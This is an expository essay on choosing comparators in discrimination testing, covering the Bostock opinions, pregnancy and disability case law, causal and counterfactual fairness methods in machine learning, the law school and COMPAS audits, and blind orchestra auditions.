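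The conflicting cues in the language model tests support some of this doubt. If a model appears to favour Black users when race is signalled by name, but white users when it is signalled by dialect, we learn very little from averaging the two results. Those cues changed other things besides race, and employers may be more consistent than language models, so this doesn't show that race never has a stable effect. But it is a good reason not to treat the result of one name swap as *the* effect of race. It is safer to report how changing these names affected these employers' decisions, and to defend separately the claim that the employers were responding to race.

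## Which features should change along with the attribute

Even when a tester knows exactly what a test changes, someone must decide what stays the same. That decision alone can determine the verdict, because "change only his sex" may describe two different comparisons. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020).

Gerald Bostock worked in child welfare for a county in Georgia. After ten years there he joined a gay softball league, and the county soon dismissed him for "unbecoming" conduct. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation, so he had to argue that the county had dismissed him because of his sex. By six votes to three, the justices held that dismissing someone merely for being gay violates the statute. (They reached the same conclusion about transgender employees.)

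### Two women to compare with one man

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and whom their employer sees as alike except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer dismisses the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman, he would have kept his job if he had been a woman. His sex is therefore a but-for cause of his dismissal. An employer does not escape liability by dismissing lesbians as well, because Title VII protects individuals, and each dismissal is a separate violation.

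Justice Alito objected in dissent that this example "loads the dice". To an employer who refuses to employ gay people, the man and the woman also differ because he is gay and she is straight. Alito added two employees to the example.

| Employee | Attracted to | Orientation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Gay | Dismissed |
| Woman | Men | Straight | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Dismissed |
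| Man | Women | Straight | Kept |

The two employees who lose their jobs, a gay man and a lesbian, differ both in their own sex and in the sex they are attracted to. They share an orientation, and Alito inferred that this was the employer's real motive. If we compare the gay man with the lesbian, changing his sex makes no difference to whether he is fired. Alito also pointed out that an employer could reject everyone who ticked a box marked "homosexual" without ever learning their sex.

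Justice Kavanaugh, also dissenting, accepted for the sake of argument that the majority was right about the literal meaning of the words, but he thought courts should follow the ordinary meaning. An employer who has to dismiss two of these four people will choose the two women if he dislikes women, and the gay man and the lesbian if he dislikes gay people. Most people would call those two different prejudices.

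Gorsuch and Alito each claimed to change only Bostock's sex, which is impossible because a person's orientation depends on their own sex and the sex they are attracted to, so any two of these facts determine the third. If we make Bostock a woman who is still attracted to men, she is straight, and if we keep her gay, she is attracted to women. It is like trying to paint a crimson block blue while keeping it crimson. Mossé and colleagues note that Gorsuch's majority opinion violates modularity just as Alito's dissent does.

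### What the comparison leaves undecided

The employees' lawyer asked the justices to imagine a man and a woman who had each married a partner called Bill the previous weekend. The employer dismisses the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. The employers' side wanted to compare the man with a woman who had married a woman. Before the ruling, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman criticised both comparisons in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*. They argue that each side chose its comparator to fit what it already believed an employer may do.

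*Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, 2022) applies the criticism to the opinions themselves. It argues that "attracted to men" and "attracted to the same sex" describe the same fact about the same man at different levels of abstraction, and that neither the wording of Title VII nor the nature of causation determines which description a judge should hold fixed.

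Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann contrast this with the law of accidents. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child. The child would still have been injured if he had been doing 70, but might have escaped injury if he had been doing 25. Courts use 25 for the comparison because that is how fast he should have been driving. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want courts to treat discrimination the same way, by first deciding what the employer owed the employee and then asking whether the employee lost his job because of the breach.

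The criticism seems right, because both comparisons give awkward results if a court applies them mechanically. Under Gorsuch's approach, an employer who disciplines a man for using the women's shower appears to discriminate, since a woman may use it. The majority did not accept that conclusion and instead left such policies for later cases.

Interracial marriage is a problem for Alito's approach. An employer who dismisses everyone with a spouse of another race applies the same rule to Black and white employees, so a four-way table like Alito's would show no discrimination. Alito agreed that this is race discrimination, but he based that conclusion on history rather than on the comparison. He reasoned that bans on "race-mixing" had helped to keep Black people subordinate, whereas discrimination against gay people had no comparable history of subjugating men or women.

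*Discrimination at a Distance* discusses a white basketball coach who loses his job because his wife is Black. If we make the coach Black, his wife could stay Black, or she could become white so that the marriage remains interracial. A racist employer might mistreat him in either case, and the comparison would then miss the employer's racism.

### A man and a woman in the same skirt

The same ambiguity can affect an experiment. Mossé and colleagues describe an audit study in which a man and a woman go to job interviews with similar résumés, are equally punctual and give the same answers. Both wear skirts and makeup. Everything an interviewer can see is matched except their sex, but only the man is defying expectations about how someone of his sex should dress.

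Here are some invented rates of job offers for an employer who cares a great deal about conventional dress.

| | Skirt and makeup | Suit, no makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 10% |
| Man | 10% | 40% |

An auditor who sent both actors in skirts would conclude that the employer favours women, but if both wore suits, the employer would seem to favour men. If each actor dressed conventionally, the auditor would find no difference. Averaging over the two outfits would also show no difference, with 25 per cent for each sex. The auditor would have to try all four combinations to discover that the employer punishes people for dressing like the other sex.

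An auditor who dresses a male and a female actor alike may believe that a man in a skirt deserves the same response as a woman in one, and want to know whether he gets it. Dressing them alike need not imply that clothing is separate from gender, just as comparing Black and white graduates of Howard University doesn't imply that the university has no racial meaning.

Courts have been inconsistent about which match to use. In *Jespersen v. Harrah's* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a casino's rule requiring female bartenders to wear makeup and forbidding male bartenders to wear it, because the bartender who sued had not shown that the dress code as a whole burdened women more than men. In effect, the court compared a woman who followed the women's rules with a man who followed the men's. The Supreme Court's later reasoning in *Bostock* weighs against that comparison.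 Gorsuch wrote that an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine doubles its liability rather than removing it.

In one kind of case, Alito himself compared a man and a woman with the same trait. He accepted that a woman whose firm rejects her for being forceful may have good evidence of sex discrimination if the firm would value forcefulness in a man. Had he described her trait as "behaving unlike one's own sex", the right comparator would have been a gentle man, and the comparison would have shown no discrimination by a firm that rejected both. He answered that the expectation of heterosexuality applies equally to both sexes, but so does the expectation that people behave as their own sex supposedly should.

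### Pregnancy

An auditor testing for sex discrimination can keep clothing the same by dressing a man in a skirt. Pregnancy can't be kept the same, so a court that insists on comparing a pregnant woman with a man must either replace the pregnancy with something else or leave it out.

General Electric paid employees who were off work through sickness or accident 60 per cent of their wages for up to 26 weeks, but it paid nothing for absences due to pregnancy. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination. The Court reasoned that the plan distinguished pregnant women from everyone else, including other women, and that it insured men and women against the same risks. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the plan covered conditions that affect only men, such as those requiring prostate surgery. The plan treats the sexes equally if we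 hold the list of insured risks fixed, but not if we ask whether it covers all the risks an employee faces.

Congress overturned the result in 1978 by amending Title VII to include pregnancy in its definition of sex discrimination and to compare pregnant workers with others similarly able or unable to work. But many employers treat some of those others better than the rest. In *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015), the company found lighter work for drivers injured on the job but not for those injured elsewhere, and it refused lighter work to a pregnant driver whose doctor had told her not to lift heavy parcels. The Supreme Court held that she was not automatically entitled to the same treatment as the best-treated group, but it let her argue that the company's reasons were too weak to justify the burden on pregnant workers. Since 2023, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has required employers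 to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy, whether or not they accommodate anyone else.

European judges abandoned the male comparator sooner. A Dutch youth training centre thought Elisabeth Dekker was the best candidate for a job but did not hire her, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her absence. The European Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that this was direct sex discrimination, even though all the candidates were women, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

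In *Webb v EMO Air Cargo*, a British company hired Carole Webb to learn the work of an employee who was about to take maternity leave. When Webb discovered that she was pregnant too, the company dismissed her. In 1992 the House of Lords thought that, under the British statute alone, the right comparator was a man who would also be unavailable when the company needed him, whatever the reason. The European court rejected this in 1994, holding that pregnancy is not comparable to an illness. The Lords then accepted that the reason for Webb's absence was a relevant circumstance, and that it could not apply to a man.

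A sick man is a poor comparator for a pregnant woman. If an employer is harsh to everyone who falls ill, it may be equally harsh to pregnant women, and the comparison will show nothing wrong.

### Disability

Disability poses a similar problem, because holding someone's abilities and behaviour fixed may also hold the disability fixed. In *Purvis v New South Wales* (2003), a state school had excluded a boy with brain damage for kicking and punching people. Most of the judges in the High Court of Australia accepted that his behaviour was part of his disability, but they compared him with an equally violent pupil who had no disability. The school would have excluded that pupil too, so the claim failed. Two dissenting judges would have compared him with a pupil who was not violent.

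The majority had a serious reason for its choice, because the school also had to protect staff and other pupils. Under the dissenters' comparator, almost any response to the violence would count as discrimination unless the school had a defence. In 2009 the Australian parliament amended the law to require reasonable adjustments and extend the defence of unjustifiable hardship, but it kept the majority's comparator.

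Britain went further by creating a disability discrimination claim that needs no comparator. In *Lewisham v Malcolm* (2008), a council wanted to evict a tenant with schizophrenia who had sublet his flat, and the House of Lords compared him with a tenant without a mental illness who had done the same. Parliament responded with section 15 of the *Equality Act*. Under it, treating a disabled person unfavourably because of something that results from the disability is discrimination unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Judges can therefore consider directly whether the treatment was justified, which was the difficult question in *Purvis*.

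Some complaints may not be about a difference in treatment. Moreau (2006), in *Equality Rights and the Relevance of Comparator Groups*, imagines a government that stops captioning parliamentary debates and provides only sign-language interpretation, on the assumption that all deaf people sign. Many deaf people prefer speech and lip-reading. One of them could complain that hearing people can follow the debates and she can't, but this leaves out her main objection, which is that the government relied on a stereotype that doesn't fit her. Moreau was criticising Canadian case law that required a comparator group at every stage of an equality claim. The Supreme Court of Canada stopped insisting on a closely matching group in *Withler v. Canada* (2011).

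### Choosing among causal paths

Computer scientists use *path-specific fairness* to specify formally which features should change. It changes the protected attribute along some paths through a causal graph and leaves it unchanged along others.

Suppose that two of Clara's six missing papers are due to the heavier teaching load her university gives women, and the other four to childcare. The toy equation for her papers becomes

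X = 18 − 2a_T − 4a_C

where a_T is the sex we use for the teaching route and a_C the sex we use for the childcare route, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The bar for tenure is still 15.

| Routes along which we change her sex | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | Refusal |
| Teaching only | 14 | Refusal |
| Childcare only | 16 | Tenure |
| Both | 18 | Tenure |

Every row uses the same graph and equation. The rows differ only in which effects of sex we think the university should have to correct, and we can't determine that from the graph.

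In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) leave this judgement to the user. They call a feature a *resolving variable* if the attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. The university's rule therefore passes, with Mike as Clara's comparator, if we classify the number of papers as resolving, and fails otherwise. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide the gap between two groups into direct effects, indirect effects and spurious effects, which come from associations that the attribute did not cause. They let the user exempt variables on grounds of business necessity, as disparate-impact law does. Both methods are useful for calculating what follows from a moral judgement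 that someone has already made.

Phenomenal World doubts that the calculation adds much, because we will keep our choice of paths if the result matches our view of what is fair and change it if not. That is too pessimistic. Someone who thinks the university should be held responsible for teaching loads but not for childcare may be surprised to find that Clara still falls one paper short. They can revise their view, but they will have learned one of its implications, and they will have to apply the revised view to other candidates too.

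The disagreement in *Bostock* can be described in the same terms. The employers treated sexual orientation as a resolving variable, so that sex could permissibly affect a dismissal through orientation, but the majority did not treat it that way. A better diagram of how employers make decisions would not have settled which side was right.

### Changing the person or changing the norm

All these comparisons change which category a person belongs to, not the category itself. Mossé and colleagues use that distinction to define two kinds of discrimination. In *attribute discrimination*, someone is treated worse than others and would not have been if her race, and only her race, had been different. In *norm discrimination*, she is treated worse than others and would not have been if different social norms had made up the category of race. They offer each as a necessary but not sufficient condition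 for direct discrimination, and do not choose between them.

Changing a person's sex can give a different result from changing what people associate with that sex. Dembroff and colleagues imagine an employer who dismisses both men and women for being emotive, sensitive and caring at work, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not save their job. But if people did not associate those qualities with women, he might not object to them. The cheerleaders in *Discrimination at a Distance* are a similar case. Their squad controls how they dress, whether they swear and whom they meet socially. A man who joined might have to obey the same rules, but only because the managers would treat him as they treat women.

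Asking about the attribute is better for deciding whether a particular employer owes a particular person a remedy. This question isolates what the employer did, taking society as it is, and an audit study can often answer it. Asking about the norm is more useful to a legislature deciding which expectations the law should try to change, or to a university reviewing its own rules. If nobody expected mothers to do most of the childcare, Clara would have had 16 papers and tenure. That is a good reason to reconsider how the university counts papers. It is weak evidence that the committee held her sex against her, since the committee did not create the expectation.

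The question about norms is also much harder to answer with evidence, because researchers can't randomly assign societies different ideas of motherhood. They can compare countries or generations. Morgan and colleagues found that the gap in publications was smaller among academics who became parents after 2000. We would expect this if norms had changed, but parental leave and nursery provision may also have changed over the same period.

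## Comparators adjusted for the attribute's effects

A tester can estimate the record a woman would have had without the effects of her sex, and compare her with a man who has that record. This man, Vincent in Clara's case, is the mutatis mutandis comparator. The tester has to estimate the record because nobody can observe how a generation of academic careers would have gone under different ideas about motherhood.

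Alvarez and Ruggieri call this kind of comparison "fairness given the difference", a phrase from a 2021 panel discussion in which Kohler-Hausmann spoke. They take it to mean that when the attribute changes, the features it has shaped should change too.

The formal definition replaces the ordinary distance d with a distance d̃ that takes the protected attribute into account:

d̃((x_i, a_i), (x_i′, a_i′)) ≤ ε and a_i ≠ a_i′

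Two people with different records can now count as similar because of their sexes. Álvarez and Ruggieri prefer to calculate d̃ in two stages, first adjusting the complainant's record and then measuring distance in the ordinary way:

d̃((x_i, a_i), (x_i′, a_i′)) = d(g(x_i, a_i), x_i′)

Here g is whatever procedure produces the adjusted record. For Clara it turns 12 papers into 18, which puts her at a distance of 0 from Vincent and 6 from Mike. Constructing g is the only difficult part of the method. Álvarez and Ruggieri use a structural causal model for it, though they think other machine-learning methods that remove an attribute's influence from data could also work.

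### Three women and their counterparts

In the tenure model, X = 18 − 6A + U, the tester infers a woman's U from her number of papers, sets A to 0, and recalculates X with the same U. A woman with 16 papers has a U of 4, because 18 − 6 + 4 = 16. As a man, she would have 18 + 4 = 22 papers.

| Woman's papers | Her U | Papers as a man | Equal rule (15 for all) | Double standard (17 for women, 15 for men) |
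|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4 | 14 | Both refused | Both refused |
| 12 | 0 | 18 | Only the man gets tenure | Only the man gets tenure |
| 16 | 4 | 22 | Both get tenure | Only the man gets tenure |

The woman with 8 papers has no case, although in this model motherhood reduced her output by as many papers as it did the others'. The woman with 12 has a case under either rule, so a tester can't tell from her result whether the committee holds women to a higher standard or applies one standard to records that motherhood has shortened. The woman with 16 does reveal the double standard, but comparing her with a man who also has 16 papers would reveal it without any theory about motherhood.

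Testing more women is of limited help. Of every 21 women in the model, six have a case under the equal rule and eight under the double standard. But the equal rule would also produce eight cases if motherhood reduced a woman's output by eight papers instead of six. Estimates of the real reduction vary so much that a tester who counted eight cases could not safely blame the committee.

### Counterfactual fairness

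Kusner and colleagues apply the same idea to a *predictor*, a program whose output Ŷ is a prediction or a decision. The predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The left side is the chance that the program gives output y to the person as she is. The right side is the chance that it would give y to her counterpart, worked out in the three steps above.

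Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor passes if it uses only things the attribute does not influence. A program can therefore estimate each person's U and base its decision on that. (Some care is needed over what counts as uninfluenced. A child's race does not cause her mother's race, so the rule would let a program use the mother's race unless someone lists that as a protected attribute too.)

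Suppose the university adopts this approach and still requires men to have 15 papers. A man with 15 papers has a U of −3, so the university must give tenure to every woman with a U of −3 or more, which means at least nine papers. Clara gets tenure, but Mike, who also has 12 papers, does not. The university has treated him worse than a woman with an identical record, which looks like direct discrimination.

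So when sex has shaped the record, and the committee knows only the record and the candidate's sex, it can't satisfy both standards with a cutoff that some candidates meet and others don't. It could satisfy both if it had another source of information about U, such as a talk that it judged the same way for everyone.

Even a perfectly accurate predictor can fail to be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to know who will default. Prejudiced employers refuse jobs to people of one race, and some of those people default because they have no income. A program that correctly predicted every default would not be counterfactually fair, because some of these borrowers would have had jobs and repaid if they had been of another race. This is a demanding standard. In the tenure case, one can argue that papers are only evidence of ability and that correcting for motherhood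 improves the evidence. That argument doesn't carry over to the lender, which wants to know whether it will be repaid, because a borrower who has no job due to prejudice still can't pay.

### Measures that preserve past bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, also use whether a perfect predictor passes as the basis for a legal classification of fairness measures. They call a measure *bias preserving* if a program that reproduced its target data without error would always satisfy it, and *bias transforming* otherwise. They argue that European discrimination law aims at *substantive* equality, which means changing the conditions that keep some groups behind, whereas *formal* equality only requires treating like cases alike.

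A program that learned from the tenure committee's past decisions under the equal rule and copied them exactly would give tenure to 67 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women.

- *Equal opportunity* requires that, among people whom the data record as successes, the program approves the same share of each group. The program approves all of them, so it passes, as any perfect copy would. Equal opportunity is bias preserving.
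- *Demographic parity* requires the program to approve the same share of each group overall. The program fails, so demographic parity is bias transforming.
- Counterfactual fairness is bias transforming too, because the program refuses Clara and would have accepted her as a man.

Álvarez and Ruggieri mistakenly describe demographic parity as bias preserving and equal opportunity as bias transforming when they summarise this work. The definition implies the reverse, and *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* lists equal opportunity among the bias-preserving measures, along with calibration and equalized odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity. The mistake does not affect the adjusted comparator, but a reader who relied on the summary might choose equal opportunity to correct past decisions and end up reproducing them.

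Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that uses a program to predict crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, and race affects where people live because housing is segregated. Equal opportunity would require the program to predict *arrests* equally well in each group, which leaves the uneven policing in place.

A bias-preserving measure is still reasonable when the target data are trustworthy. Wachter and colleagues stress that people who choose a bias-transforming measure must still decide explicitly which biases the system should have.

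### The law school experiment

How much difference the choice of comparator makes depends on how strongly the attribute has shaped the record. Álvarez and Ruggieri measured this using data on 21,790 American law school applicants, of whom 43.8 per cent were women and 16.1 per cent were not white. They invented an admissions rule that uses only undergraduate grades, on a scale up to 4, and the score on the law school admission test, on a scale up to 48:

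admit if 0.6 × grades + 0.4 × test score exceeds 20.8

They checked this rule with two methods. One, *situation testing*, is named after the practice of sending matched testers to an employer or landlord, but here a computer searches past records for the matches. For each complainant, say a woman, it finds the k women and the k men whose grades and test scores are closest to hers. If the rule rejects a larger share of the women than of the men, the method flags her as a possible victim of discrimination.

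*Counterfactual situation testing* uses the same group of women, who resemble the complainant, but compares them with men whose records resemble her adjusted one. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's bank example, the complainant has a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. Their causal model estimates that if she were a man, she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.

The table gives the number of law school applicants each method flagged.

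| Neighbours in each group (k) | Race, features fixed | Race, features adjusted | Sex, features fixed | Sex, features adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 50 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 200 | 75 | 476 | 368 | 449 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

With 100 neighbours, adjusting the features raises the share of non-white applicants flagged from 1.83 to 11.41 per cent. The share of women flagged rises only from 2.71 to 3.10 per cent, and with 25 neighbours the adjusted method flags fewer women than the ordinary one.

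The contrast follows from the effects in the fitted causal model, where being non-white lowers grades by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64. Changing an applicant's race to white therefore adds 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64, or about 2 points, to the admission score. Being a woman raises grades by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61, so changing a woman into a man adds less than 0.2 points, and few women are close enough to the cutoff for that to change the admission decision.

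The rule doesn't use race or sex, so applicants with identical grades and test scores always get the same decision, and exact matching would flag nobody. The 64 and 258 cases found with fixed features must therefore come from neighbours who are similar but not identical. These cases become more numerous as the groups grow and the matches get looser. Álvarez and Ruggieri also used the strictest version of the test, in which a single extra rejection in a group of 100 is enough to flag a case, and left out the confidence intervals that the adjusted method can provide.

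The difference between 258 and 296 women is therefore too small to mean much, but the difference between 64 and 400 non-white applicants is too large to dismiss in this way. The larger difference shows that many non-white applicants would have met the cutoff with the higher scores the model gives them as white applicants. It isn't evidence that the rule treated anyone differently because of race. Álvarez and Ruggieri wrote the rule, so we know that it did not.

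### Different models, same data

The 400 cases also depend on the causal model, in which race accounts for the whole average difference of 4.64 test points and nothing influences both an applicant's recorded race and the test score. More data of the same kind would not show whether that is right.

Even a correct graph is not enough to identify a particular woman's counterpart. Compare the tenure equation with a rival in which the background factors that help men publish hold women back:

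X = 18 + U for men, X = 12 − U for women

Because U is spread evenly around zero, the rival model exactly matches the first model's counts of men and women at each number of papers. Even if an experiment could assign sex at random, it couldn't distinguish the two models, although they have different implications for individuals.

| Woman's papers | As a man, original equation | As a man, rival equation |
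|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 | 22 | 14 |

Under the equal rule, the woman with 8 papers has no case in the original model but a good one in the rival model. The rival model is far-fetched, but milder versions of it are plausible. For example, willingness to spend months at a foreign laboratory might raise a father's output a lot and a mother's hardly at all.

One response is to calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Under the equal rule, 14 of every 21 men and 8 of every 21 women get tenure. If 21 women had been men, 14 would have got tenure. At most eight of those 14 have it already, so at least six of the 13 refused women would have gained it. At most, all 13 would have gained it. The original equation gives six and the rival gives 13, so neither limit can be tightened without further assumptions.

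*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) automates this kind of reasoning for larger models and applies it to COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two previous charges, it is fairly clear that being a man would have raised the chance of a score above 5, but the size of the increase could be anywhere from 8 to 47 percentage points.

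Their result for race is more surprising. Black defendants were about 25 points more likely than others to get a high score, but the counterfactual effect of race was exactly zero because the causal graph had no path of arrows from race to the score. An algorithm that searches data for possible causal structures had produced this graph with the help of a few assumptions. The graph linked race to defendants' charges and criminal records only through hidden common causes, perhaps including where people live. By Kusner and colleagues' definition, COMPAS was therefore fair to Black defendants. But Rho and colleagues attribute a gap of 23 to 28 points to the hidden causes and argue that it should still count as unfair.

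*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* reached the opposite conclusion with COMPAS data. But it tested three new prediction models, trained on the court records without race, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Its search algorithm assumed that there were no hidden common causes and was set to place race, sex and age before all other variables in the causal order. Repeating the search on 100 resampled datasets gave 352 graphs. Depending on the model, changing white defendants' race to Black turned 27 to 42 per cent of the predictions that they would not reoffend into predictions that they would. The choice of graph made little difference.

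That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because none of the 352 graphs contained a hidden common cause. The range measures disagreement only among the graphs the method considered, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, even without hidden causes.

Some assumptions are easy to defend, though. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* also tested models that predict income from census records. With no restriction on the graph, the audit suggested that the models did not discriminate by sex, but this result was very uncertain. Once the researchers assumed that education, occupation and working hours can't cause a person's sex, the audit found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women.

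Álvarez and Ruggieri reply to these criticisms that a causal model at least makes people state their assumptions, which is useful when they disagree. I think that is a good reason to use such models to explore what a rule does to a group, but a poor reason to tell a court that Clara would have had 18 papers.

### Whose record is the standard?

Counterfactual situation testing gives a woman a man's record and a non-white applicant a white person's record. This can make the favoured group look like the norm from which everyone else departs.

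In the law school model, women have higher grades than men, so a woman's male counterpart has lower grades than she does. If the aim is to remove the effects of disadvantage, it is hard to see why the comparison should lower her grades. The method adjusts for every difference that the model attributes to sex, whether or not the difference harmed her.

Vincent's record raises a similar problem. He may have written 18 papers because someone else looked after his children. If parents shared the work equally, Clara and Vincent might both have written 15. That would still get her tenure, but only just. If the bar were 16, whether she got tenure would depend on which of the two imagined worlds we used.

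A defender can answer the charge that the method treats men as ideal by saying that the man's record is only a way to measure how much being a woman disadvantaged her. Kusner and colleagues' definition is also symmetrical, since it requires the program to give a man the same answer he would have had as a woman. These answers rebut the charge, but they don't settle which world a tester should imagine when men's records depend on women's unpaid work.

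### Answering for other people's wrongs

The adjusted comparator can also count against a university that had no part in the childcare arrangements that left Clara with fewer papers, or against a lender that has never discriminated against anyone. It would be unfair to call either guilty of direct discrimination.

But a claim of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on who caused the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues report that several legal scholars go further and infer from Europe's ban on indirect discrimination a duty to prevent inequality, whoever caused it. No clear general duty like this exists yet, and it is unsettled what one would require. European law does allow some positive action for disadvantaged groups, within limits, so Mike would not necessarily win his case against a university that made allowance for motherhood.

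The adjusted comparison seems most useful here for estimating how much a rule disadvantages a group. That disadvantage is a reason to ask the university to justify the rule. Who should pay to correct it is a separate question. Making the lender pay for employers' prejudice might be good policy, but it needs an argument about how to share the burden, which the counterfactual doesn't provide.

Álvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparator as their response to Kohler-Hausmann, and it meets her complaint that the standard comparison ignores how race and sex shape the rest of a person's life. It doesn't meet the constructivist objection that these features are partly what race or sex *is*. In one respect it is more open to that objection than the standard comparator, because a tester needs an equation for how sex affects the number of papers to compare Clara with Vincent, but only needs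 to find a man with 12 papers to compare her with Mike.

### Keeping the attribute and changing the rest

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, try to avoid the problem by never changing the attribute. They ask what would have to be different for Clara, as a woman, to get tenure, rather than what would have happened to her as a man. Loftus also helped propose counterfactual fairness.

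This is a *backtracking* counterfactual. It keeps every equation in the model unchanged and works backwards from a different result to the starting conditions that could have produced it. Because it involves no intervention on sex, it doesn't require the assumption of modularity.

Clara has a U of 0. Under the equal rule, a woman gets tenure if her U is at least 3, and a man if his is at least −3. Under the double standard, a woman needs at least 5. Bynum and colleagues define a person's *opportunity* to achieve a result as the conditions that would lead to it, and the *effort* required as the distance between those conditions and her present situation. Clara would need to raise her U by 3 under the equal rule and by 5 under the double standard.

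The tester can also work out the number of papers needed, which is the same for both sexes only under the equal rule. So, unlike the adjusted comparator, a backtracking analysis can distinguish the two rules at Clara's own record. But the tester has to know how the committee decides, and someone has to specify which conditions a person could have changed. The analysis also doesn't show whether the university refused Clara because she is a woman, which was her original question.

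Bynum and colleagues define several standards of fairness in these terms. One requires that everyone have the same opportunities to get a given result. They tested four predictors against this standard on law school data of the kind Kusner and colleagues had used. One predictor was built to be counterfactually fair, and another gave random answers. All four failed when the researchers counted the admission test score among a person's opportunities.

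Even a random predictor can be unfair in this sense, as the tenure model shows. If the university awarded posts by lottery, the women who won would on average have six fewer papers than the men who won. This is the same gap as among all the candidates, because the lottery gives everyone the same chance. Bynum and colleagues conclude that no change to the predictor can meet the standard in such a case, and that someone would have to change whatever made the records unequal.

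## When tests that hold all else fixed remain useful

The tenure committee cannot undo any effect motherhood had on how many papers Clara wrote. But it might also value her 12 papers less than it would value a man's, and comparing her with Mike is a sensible way to find out. The standard comparison suits questions about how a particular decision-maker behaves much better than questions about the world that produced the applicants.

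The result is more trustworthy when the tester controls everything the decision-maker sees, because then no unrecorded talk or warm letter of reference can differ between the two applicants. It is also more trustworthy when the tester can change the signal of the attribute, such as a name, without changing how the decision-maker interprets everything else. For example, an employer may attribute a two-year gap in a résumé to childcare if the name is a woman's and to illness or prison if it is a man's. A difference in callbacks would still show that the employer treats the same résumé differently depending on the name, but we couldn't easily tell what the employer objected to. Using a résumé without the gap would make the result easier to interpret.

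Sometimes the standard comparator is the only practical one, because nobody has a credible model of how the attribute affected the other features. Estimates of how much motherhood reduces academics' yearly output range from no detectable effect to about a third. Comparing Clara with Vincent requires such a figure, and Álvarez and Ruggieri accept that constructing him takes more imagination than finding Mike. Without a credible model, we can't answer the question about motherhood for Clara individually, and comparing her with Mike doesn't answer it either.

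| Question | Comparator | What a gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee hold Clara's sex against her? | Ceteris paribus: men with her record, plus matched pairs with other records | Evidence of a double standard at that record |
| Would she have got tenure without the effects of being a woman? | Mutatis mutandis: a man with the record she would have had | A lost opportunity, if the estimate of that record is right |
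| Does counting papers disadvantage women? | No individual; the success rates of women and men | A reason to ask the university to justify the rule |
| Did the university's earlier treatment of women affect the result? | Men equally qualified before that treatment | Earlier and present discrimination combined |

### Auditions behind a screen

Orchestra auditions come close to the best conditions for the standard comparison. In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began to screen players from the jury's view, at least in the early rounds. Goldin and Rouse's *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000) used this change to test for sex discrimination. The jury knows each candidate behind the screen only by number. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps that might reveal that a candidate is a woman. At others, the personnel manager may ask her to take off her shoes and then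 make the sound of footsteps himself.

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 people between the late 1950s and 1995. The most useful records are those of musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen, because comparing people with themselves removes any lasting difference in ability. The outcome compared is the share who advanced to the next round or, in the final, won.

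| Round | Women, visible | Women, screened | Men, visible | Men, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 19.3% | 28.6% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Semifinal | 56.8% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 36.8% |
| Final | 8.7% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 0% |

Goldin and Rouse estimated that, after allowing for each musician's ability, the year and other factors, the screen raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries and 33 in finals, but lowered them by 24 in semifinals. All three estimates are between 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2. So the evidence that the screen hurt women in semifinals is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them in the other rounds. The estimate for finals also rests on very few people, with women winning four of their 17 attempts behind a screen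 and two of 23 in full view.

People often cite the study for a much firmer conclusion, that blind auditions raised women's chances of advancing by 50 per cent. Flam (2019), in *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*, reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where that figure came from. It may come from the rise from 19.3 to 28.6 per cent, an increase of about a half. The blog post *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that among all the musicians, including those who auditioned only with or only without a screen, men did relatively better behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens may have attracted weaker female candidates, but they could not show this from their data.

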